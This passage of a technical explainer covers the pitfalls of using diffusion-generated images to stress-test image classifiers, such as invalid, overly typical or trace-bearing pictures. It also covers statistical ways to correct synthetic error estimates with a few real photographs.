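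Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checkers, which reject an image if a network trained on the original data can't reconstruct it well. On ImageNet, both checkers accepted all 70 images on which the human judges agreed, including the six that the judges had rejected. The checkers were therefore right about 64 of the 70 images, even though they detected none of the invalid ones. They explain that the network had learned so many small visual features from ImageNet that it could reconstruct almost anything, including a meaningless patchwork.

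Testers can remove most of the effect of missing objects by inspecting only the failures. Multiplying the observed error rate by the valid share of the failures gives q × (error on valid images), where q is the valid share of all images. In the Imagen example, 4.9% × 70% is about 3.4%, close to the true 3.5%. The estimate is much too low when many images are invalid. Inspecting only the failures also misses most images with missing contexts, because they are mostly among the successes.

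### Pictures that are too typical

Valid images can still be too easy. One cause is guidance, a setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt. At each step of generation, the program estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. Maryam and colleagues note that a higher setting makes images fit the prompt better but can make them less varied. A tester who raises guidance to get fewer invalid images may therefore also get images that are more typical and so easier.

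Newer generators follow prompts better but seem to produce a narrower range of pictures from short prompts. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* used 13 generators from 2022 to 2025 to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. The newer ones often put the object in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background. The study also measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close to them in CLIP's image space. Many of the newer generators repeated a few common views, so their images clustered densely around some of the photographs but their coverage was low.

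For nine of the 13 generators, a classifier trained on the generator's images scored above 90% on new images from the same generator but only 9.9% to 39.4% on photographs. A classifier trained on photographs scored 73.0%.

Across all 13 generators, the Pearson correlation between the two scores is −0.45. It would be −0.63 without Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose classifier scored only 51.6% even on that generator's images. With so few generators, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is wide and includes zero (−0.80 to 0.13), so the rank correlation of −0.77 is stronger evidence that the relationship is negative.

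This is compatible with the positive correlation that Odunlami and colleagues found across 90 networks, because they compared the networks on images from one generator at a time. In the invented figures below, one generator's pictures vary more than the other's.

| Generator (invented) | Network | Accuracy, generated | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Weak | 70% | 35% |
| Varied | Strong | 80% | 45% |
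| Narrow | Weak | 95% | 10% |
| Narrow | Strong | 98% | 15% |

For each generator, the stronger network does better on both generated images and photographs. Switching to the narrow generator raises accuracy on generated images and lowers it on photographs, because the narrow generator's images are easy to classify but a network learns little from them about the variety in real photographs. A tester can therefore use one generator's images to compare networks, but high scores on them don't show that the generator is good.

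In another experiment in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a ResNet-50 was increasingly accurate on images from newer generators. It had been trained on photographs, like most classifiers in stress tests. Replacing an old generator with a new one may therefore lower the error rate on synthetic images even if the classifier is no better on photographs.

The generated images became more varied when the researchers used longer prompts, which were two- or three-sentence descriptions of real photographs written by a language model. Testers can't use this method for a rare context if they have no photographs of it. They could instead describe ordinary photographs and add the context to each description, though that might produce more invalid images.

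### What easy pictures do to the accuracy drop

Easy pictures affect the accuracy drop as well as the error rate. Suppose a classifier's safety margins across images follow a bell curve, and it errs whenever the margin is below zero. An error rate of 20% on ordinary photographs corresponds to an average margin of 0.84 standard deviations. If a context lowers the average by 0.46 standard deviations, the error rate rises to 35%.

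Easier generated images might have an average margin of 1.64, which gives an error rate of 5%. Lowering this margin by the same 0.46 raises the error rate to only 12%. Accuracy then drops by 7 points instead of 15, but the error rate more than doubles instead of rising 1.75-fold. This could explain why the context raised the error rate by a larger factor on generated images than on photographs in all four cases described earlier from the larger web check by Wiles and colleagues.

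Some generators make pictures that aren't easy to classify. SDXL, for example, tends to make art-like pictures when the prompt is vague, and a classifier trained on photographs may misclassify those more often.

### Traces that people rarely notice

Generated images also contain patterns that computers detect much better than people do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four leading open generators and trained a ResNet-50 to tell which one had made each picture. It was right every time on images from 200 ImageNet classes it had not seen in training. People choosing between two generators were right 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The network was still 99% accurate when the images were only 8×8 pixels.

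Texture statistics were enough to identify the generator in 99.8% of cases, and the object's outline in 59.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some differences between the generators matter for stress tests. For example, Qwen-Image's images had the largest objects and often had dark, green backgrounds, while HunyuanImage's backgrounds were often sunlit.

When a prompt doesn't specify a background, the generator determines it, so the baseline for an accuracy drop depends on the generator. With Imagen, a green background made errors on Persian cats about six times as common. If a generator often produces green backgrounds by default, its baseline images would already include some of that effect, and the test would understate the accuracy drop for cats on grass.

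Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, used CLIP to study how generated images differ from photographs. They had a chat model describe real photographs, then gave the descriptions to four generators to produce a matching set of images. When a simple classifier using CLIP's image features compared one generated image with one photograph, it gave the generated image the higher score about 92% of the time. By CLIP's measure, the generated images had neater framing and cleaner low-light areas, while the photographs looked more like documentary or instant-film pictures. These correlations don't prove that the classifier relied on those differences.

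### Do the traces change a classifier's answers?

Neither of these studies tested whether the traces affect how models name objects. A trace can be easy to detect without changing any answer. CLIP represents an image as a vector x and each class phrase as a vector t, and it scores the class by x · t. If a trace adds a vector d to the image, class 1's lead over class 2 changes by

d · (t₁ − t₂)

If d is at right angles to every such difference between class phrases, CLIP gives the same answers with or without the trace.

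Willi and colleagues provide a hint that the traces could matter. CLIP computes image features and then projects them into the space it shares with text, where it classifies the image. Training the detector on the projected features instead of the original ones lowered its success rate only from 92.1% to 89.3%. Most of the information about whether an image is generated therefore remains after the projection, though it may not affect the class CLIP assigns.

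Traces that a generator leaves in its images can change how image-search models score them. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that models which match images to text tend to rank generated images above real ones, even when the generated images are no more relevant to the query. It attributes this to extra information that the image encoder adds to its output when it processes generated images.

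But a trace that raises an image's score by the same amount for every phrase doesn't change the image's class, because classification picks the highest-scoring phrase for that image. It does move the image up in search results, which rank many images by their scores for one phrase.

Such a boost would also help generated images pass a CLIP filter with a fixed threshold. This may partly explain why the object check that Vendrow and colleagues used rejected a smaller share of plain generated images than of photographs.

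A more direct test is to pass photographs through the generator with no change requested and count the new errors. In LANCE and ImageNet-E, this lowered accuracy by between zero and 5 points. It mainly tests the step that compresses and restores an image, which does alter fine detail. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* includes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on photographs that had passed through this step and tested them on untouched photographs:

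| Compression step | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, fine detail only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 37.6% |
| SDXL | 69.7% | 37.1% |
| Flux | 70.6% | 37.7% |

The generators degraded fine detail far more than the image as a whole, and the newer Flux was no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5. A classifier that relies on fine texture may therefore make extra errors on generated images. If the damage is equal in images with and without the context, much of it cancels out when the accuracy drop between them is calculated.

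The test with unchanged photographs probably misses other traces. When Peng and colleagues passed all their generated images through the same compression model, their network still identified the generator more than 99% of the time. This suggests that many traces come from how a generator creates a picture's composition and texture. It doesn't create these from scratch when it only restores a photograph.

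### Does CLIP have an advantage on images made with CLIP?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so a test on its images could miss mistakes that the encoder shares with a CLIP classifier. If the encoder always represented "crane" as the bird, the generator would produce a bird, the classifier would label it "crane", and the test would count that label as correct. The same classifier might fail on photographs of construction cranes.

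The evidence for a general advantage is weak. Such an advantage may explain why CLIP did better when Malik and colleagues redrew backgrounds from the class name, but redrawing them this way added clues that could help any model that uses backgrounds.

Other results suggest that generated images can be easy to classify even when neither the generator nor the classifier uses CLIP. The ResNet-50 tested by Wiles and colleagues made far fewer errors on Imagen's plain pictures than on photographs. Imagen processes its prompts with T5, a language model trained only on text. In LANCE, which uses Stable Diffusion, random edits hurt CLIP's performance much more than a ResNet-50's, the opposite of what we would expect if CLIP had a general advantage on generated images.

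Using the same model as both generator and classifier does seem to affect measured accuracy. To classify an image with a diffusion model, a program adds noise to the image, has the model estimate that noise once for each candidate description, and picks the description that gives the most accurate estimate. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) reports high accuracy when such a classifier is tested on images generated by the same model, and lower accuracy on images from other generators. Because the classifier and generator share every part, this result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a text encoder.

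No published study seems to have tested the effect of the text encoder separately. A tester could run CLIP and an unrelated classifier on images from two versions of one generator that differ only in their text encoder. If CLIP scored 92% with the CLIP encoder and 88% with the other, while the unrelated classifier scored 90% and 89%, the CLIP encoder would give CLIP an advantage of 4 − 1 = 3 points. That would make CLIP look more robust than it is and could move CLIP models up a ranking.

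### Too many blue crayfish

Every picture in a set can be valid and realistic while the mix is wrong. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 of Imagen's plain crayfish and found that 9% contained a blue one, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. If a classifier has the same error rate on each variant in generated images and photographs, then

synthetic error − real error = sum over variants of (generated share − real share) × error on the variant

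If a classifier misclassified 50% of blue crayfish and 5% of the others, its error rate would be about 9% on the generated set and 5% on crayfish in their natural proportions. The real effect must have been much smaller, because the ResNet-50 misclassified only 0.93% of Imagen's crayfish. Even if every error was on a blue crayfish, it misclassified only about one in ten blue crayfish.

The right proportion also depends on which photographs the tester wants to predict failures on. People may photograph a blue crayfish more often than a brown one, so blue ones may be more common in web photographs than in rivers.

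Generated images may lack some variants altogether. ImageNet's training set includes a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which Wiles and colleagues say a generator might almost never produce from a plain prompt. The measured error rate will be too low if a hard variant is missing and too high if an easy one is, as happened when Stable Diffusion generated plates without food.

Testers can look for this fault by counting variants in a random sample of each source. If a variant is absent from 100 generated images, it probably makes up less than about 3% of the generator's output. Weighting under-represented variants more heavily corrects the mix, but can't help with a variant the generator never produces.

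### Faults that cancel and how to check for them

Generated images that are too typical lower the measured error rate, and images missing the object can raise it, so the two faults can cancel out. A classifier might err on 20% of photographs in some context but on only 10% of valid generated images, because those are too typical. If the object is missing from 11% of all the generated images and each of those counts as an error, the measured rate is 0.89 × 10% + 11%, or 19.9%. This nearly matches the rate on photographs, even though more than half of the generated failures don't show the object.

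The table lists the likely direction of each fault and a way to check for it.

| Fault | Error rate | Accuracy drop | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong object | Overstated | Overstated if more common in the context | Inspect the failures |
| Missing context | Usually understated | Usually understated | Inspect a random sample, including correct answers |
| Typical, central views | Understated | Often understated in points, overstated as a ratio | Compare ordinary generated images with ordinary photographs |
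| Art-like style | Probably overstated | Depends on whether the context changes the style | Inspect both sets for pictures that don't look like photographs |
| Altered fine detail | Probably overstated | Partly cancels if equal in both sets | Pass photographs through the generator unchanged |
| Unusual default background | Either | Understated if it resembles the tested context | Repeat the baseline with other generators or named backgrounds |
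| Text encoder shared with CLIP | Perhaps understated for CLIP models | Unknown | Change only the text encoder and compare with an unrelated classifier |
| Over-produced variant | Overstated if the variant is hard, understated if easy | Either | Count variants in generated images and photographs |
| Missing variant | Understated if the variant is hard, overstated if easy | Either | Look for variants that appear only in photographs |

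## Correcting a synthetic estimate with a few real photographs

Generator faults can raise or lower an error rate, so no fixed adjustment will correct every synthetic estimate. Researchers can use a few real photographs to measure the adjustment a particular test needs. Survey statisticians have long done something similar when they have a cheap, inaccurate measurement for everyone and an accurate one for only a few people. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the method to work published in 1976.

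### The difference estimator

Suppose a tester has a list of N contexts and wants to know a classifier's average error rate on photographs across all of them. Generated images give a synthetic error rate S for every context. Photographs give a real error rate R, but only for n contexts, which the tester picks at random. The difference estimator is

estimate = (mean of S over all N contexts) + (mean of R − S over the n photographed contexts)

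Suppose a classifier has an average error rate of 12% on generated images across 1,000 contexts. The tester photographs 20 of those contexts and finds an average error rate of 21% on the photographs, compared with 14% on the generated images for the same 20. The average gap is 7 points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 contexts is 12% plus 7 points, or 19%. Using the photographs alone would give an estimate of 21%, but these 20 contexts were slightly harder than average on the generated images.

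The estimator is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over all the random choices the tester could have made. Every context has the same chance of selection, so the expected gap in the photographed contexts equals the mean gap over all N. The expected estimate is therefore

mean(S) + [mean(R) − mean(S)] = mean(R)

The synthetic rates cancel, so this holds even if every one of them is wrong. A single estimate can still be off, typically by more when the gap between synthetic and real error rates varies more between contexts. A generator that lowers the error rate by exactly 10 points in every context adds no error to the estimate.

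### How many photographs the generated images can replace

If the gap varies a lot, the correction can add more noise than it removes. The tester can limit this with a weight w:

estimate = (mean of R over the n contexts) + w × (mean of S over all N − mean of S over the n)

A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the generated images. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate is

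[Var(R) − 2w × Cov(R, S) + w² × Var(S)] / n

This is smallest when w = Cov(R, S) / Var(S). Substituting that weight gives

(1 − ρ²) × Var(R) / n

where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic error rates across contexts. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the same result for the general technique, which statisticians call control variates. Since Var(R) / n is the variance from photographs alone, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of it. That is worth 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8 times as many photographed contexts. A correlation of 0.5 is worth only a third more, and a correlation of 0 is worth nothing.

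If the real and synthetic rates vary equally, a fixed weight of 1 gives a lower variance than the photographs alone only when ρ is above 0.5, and it doubles the variance when ρ is 0. The right weight can also correct a difference in scale. If every synthetic rate is exactly half the real one, a weight of 2 makes the estimate exact.

No published study seems to report ρ across contexts for diffusion images. Loiseau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for night scenes, but it can't be used here because they compared many models in one context rather than one model in many contexts.

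Results from robotics show how much the gain can vary. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired real tests with simulated ones. For a driverless car at intersections, the real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired tests plus 781 more simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real tests. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding simulations to 200 real tests barely made the estimate more precise. The method also allows pairing by category, such as urban night driving, which suits generated images that don't reproduce a particular photograph.

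The formula also assumes that each error rate measured from photographs is exact. Suppose that real error rates average 20% across contexts, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that ρ would be 0.8 if the tester could measure them perfectly. With 20 photographs per context, sampling noise lowers the correlation to about 0.7, and adding the generated images helps as much as photographing about twice as many contexts, instead of 2.8 times as many. With one photograph per context, it helps only as much as photographing about 10% more contexts. The method therefore helps most when reaching a new context costs much more than taking another picture there.

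Testers must also estimate the best weight, usually from the same few contexts. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, an estimated weight beats real data alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 contexts and 0.14 for 50. Using the same measurements for both the weight and the average can also bias the estimate and make its confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the measurements into halves avoids the bias but raises the threshold for 10 contexts to 0.58.

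### Contexts that nobody can photograph

The proof that the estimator is unbiased requires every context to have some chance of selection. The rarest contexts may have none, and these are often the reason for using generated images in the first place. If a share m of the contexts can't be photographed, the expected error of the unweighted estimate is

m × (mean gap where photographs are possible − mean gap where they are not)

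Suppose the real failure rate exceeds the synthetic one by 3 points in the 70% of contexts that can be photographed and by 13 points in the other 30%. The corrected estimate will then be 3 points too low on average, however many photographs the tester takes. The tester can't detect this error from the photographs, because none of them come from the contexts with the larger gap. Such a difference between contexts is plausible, since generators are more likely to make mistakes with unusual combinations of objects.

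Testers can photograph some of these contexts by staging the scene. For the others, Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose estimating the gap between the real and synthetic failure rates from similar cases with real data. In the simplest version, a tester with 19 photographed contexts subtracts the synthetic rate from the real rate in each, then adds the smallest and largest of these gaps to the missing context's synthetic rate to get a 90% interval. If the gaps range from −4 to +15 points and the synthetic rate is 20%, the interval is 16% to 35%. A 95% interval needs at least 39 photographed contexts.

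This works no matter how poor the generated images are, as long as the missing context is exchangeable with the others, meaning it could just as well have been any of them. Tan and Zrnic prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as this assumption fails. But a tester can't measure how badly it fails without photographs of the missing context, and a context that nobody can photograph is probably not typical of the list. Tan and Zrnic tested the method on opinion surveys and automated grading of AI systems, not on images.

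### A corrected average does not correct each context

Using the average gap to correct the error rate for a single context introduces bias if the gap in that context differs from the average. If the average gap is 7 points but the gap in snow is 2, the corrected rate for snow will be 5 points too high. Mozer shows that this kind of bias doesn't shrink as the amount of real data grows.

The accuracy drop has a similar problem. If a tester adds the same gap to the error rates for snow and for ordinary images, the gap cancels in the subtraction and leaves the original synthetic drop. Measuring a separate gap for each group fixes this. But for a single context, the unweighted estimator then becomes S + (R − S), which equals R, the error rate on the real photographs. To find out whether one suspected failure is real, the tester therefore has to photograph that context and rely on the photographs.

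### How many photographs confirm one failure

The number of photographs depends on the size of the difference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the expected error rates in the context and on ordinary photographs, and let p be their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many photographs per condition:

[1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

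| Error, ordinary photographs | Error in context | Photographs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 15 |
| 5% | 25% | 49 |
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |

Distinguishing a 25% failure rate from a 5% one therefore requires roughly 50 photographs in the context and 50 ordinary ones, or nearly 60 of each with the stricter Fisher's exact test. With 30 of each, as in the first web check by Wiles and colleagues, a tester would detect this difference only about half the time.

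These numbers hold only if the photographs are independent. Fifty pictures of ten benches, five of each, provide less information than one picture each of 50 benches. If the correlation between results for the same bench is 0.5, the fifty pictures provide only as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent pictures.

Testing many suspected failures also requires more photographs. If 20 suspected failures are all false alarms, testing each at the 5% significance level would wrongly confirm one on average. Dividing the significance level by 20 prevents most such mistakes, but distinguishing a 25% failure rate from a 5% rate then requires about 94 photographs per condition.

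### When photographs are plentiful but labels are scarce

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to combine a few accurate labels with many machine predictions. For an average, its formula is the difference estimator. The usual setting differs from a synthetic stress test because all the data are real and only some of the labels come from a machine. The basic version also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population.

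*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to five ResNets on ImageNet photographs. It treated each network's confidence in its top answer as a prediction of whether that answer was right, then used a small random set of labelled photographs to correct the average confidence over the rest. Matching the precision of this estimate with labels alone would take about 50% more labelled photographs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between confidence and correctness.

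A network's overconfidence doesn't bias the result, because for any fixed weight the labelled photographs correct the error on average. If the confidence scores are uninformative, the tester gains little or nothing. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a version that reverts to ordinary testing when the automatic labels are too inaccurate. A carmaker with thousands of unlabelled photographs of snowy roads could use these methods, but they can't help a tester who has no photographs of snow.

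### Fitting a generator to a small test set

3S Testing creates synthetic test cases, mainly for tables of data rather than images. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on a real test set, such as census records, then used it to produce extra rows for small groups of people. The generator can learn patterns from the whole table and apply them to a group with few members.

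Across combinations of two traits, such as race and sex, the average error in estimated performance was 11.9 with synthetic rows and 20.3 with the small real test set alone, measured against a much larger set of real data. Van Breugel and colleagues estimated uncertainty by training several generators and measuring how much their results differed.

These intervals performed well in the experiments, but they aren't guaranteed to when the generators are poor. Several generators can give similar estimates because they share the same error. In one comparison, estimates from the chosen type of generator differed from the true accuracy by 0.3 points for the largest racial group but by 17.6 points for a group that made up 9% of the data. That error varied by about 0.3 points between runs, so it was not just random noise. For groups with fewer than ten real rows, the intervals became so wide that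 the researchers advise collecting more data.

This is only an analogy for image tests, because a diffusion model has usually learned from pictures other than the tester's photographs, and an image has no column that records whether it shows snow.

### Fifteen photographs and 1,000 generated images

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion images directly, but for a different purpose. Its method builds on conformal prediction, which makes a classifier output a set of possible labels instead of one. The set is meant to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Conformal prediction scores how poorly each label fits the image, and uses images with known labels to decide how high a score to allow. With fewer than 19 such images, ordinary conformal prediction can reach 95% only by listing every label.

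The new method takes the cutoff from generated images but uses the real photographs to set a lower and an upper limit on it. If the cutoff falls outside these limits, the method uses the nearer limit. Bashari and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet classes with CLIP, using 15 photographs and 1,000 Stable Diffusion images. In a second experiment, they used that many of each for every class.

The sets were too large to be useful with photographs alone, and with generated images alone they included the correct label less often than intended for some classes. The combined method produced smaller sets and stayed within its guaranteed range, even for Siberian huskies, whose generated images differed greatly from the photographs. Images from FLUX gave similar results.

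The method guarantees a minimum rate of including the correct label, which the user can set at 80%, for example, and the guarantee holds for any generated images. The rate is an average over the population of photographs on which the classifier will run, and the calibration photographs must come from that same population. The method can limit the damage from a failure in snow, but it can't measure the failure because it doesn't estimate an error rate. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other statistical tasks, with error control that also holds when the synthetic data are poor.

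### An order for checking one suspected failure

Real photographs take the most effort to collect, so it makes sense to first rule out failures caused by the generator's mistakes. Checking 20 suspected failures, each in a different class, would take about 2,000 photographs, with 50 for each of two conditions per failure. If easier checks eliminate 15 of the suspected failures, the remaining five need about 500.

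1. Inspect the generated images for validity, including some that the classifier got right. Remove those without the object or the context, preferably without knowing the classifier's answers, and recalculate the error rate. If the failure disappears, the generator probably caused it.
2. Compare the result with images that the same generator made without the context. If the classifier does just as badly on these, the context is probably not the cause. This step would have raised doubts about the plates on grass, because the ordinary generated plates were also nearly all empty.
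3. Repeat both sets with a second generator, ideally one with a different text encoder. If the failure recurs, it is less likely to be a quirk of one generator, though both may share a fault. If it doesn't recur, look for differences between the two sets of pictures, since one of those differences may be the real cause.
4. Photograph the object in the context and in ordinary surroundings, with about 50 independent pictures of each if the expected error rates are 25% and 5%. Decide on the number and the matching rules beforehand, and keep every valid photograph whatever the classifier answers. If it makes no errors on 50 photographs in the context, its true error rate there is probably below 6%.
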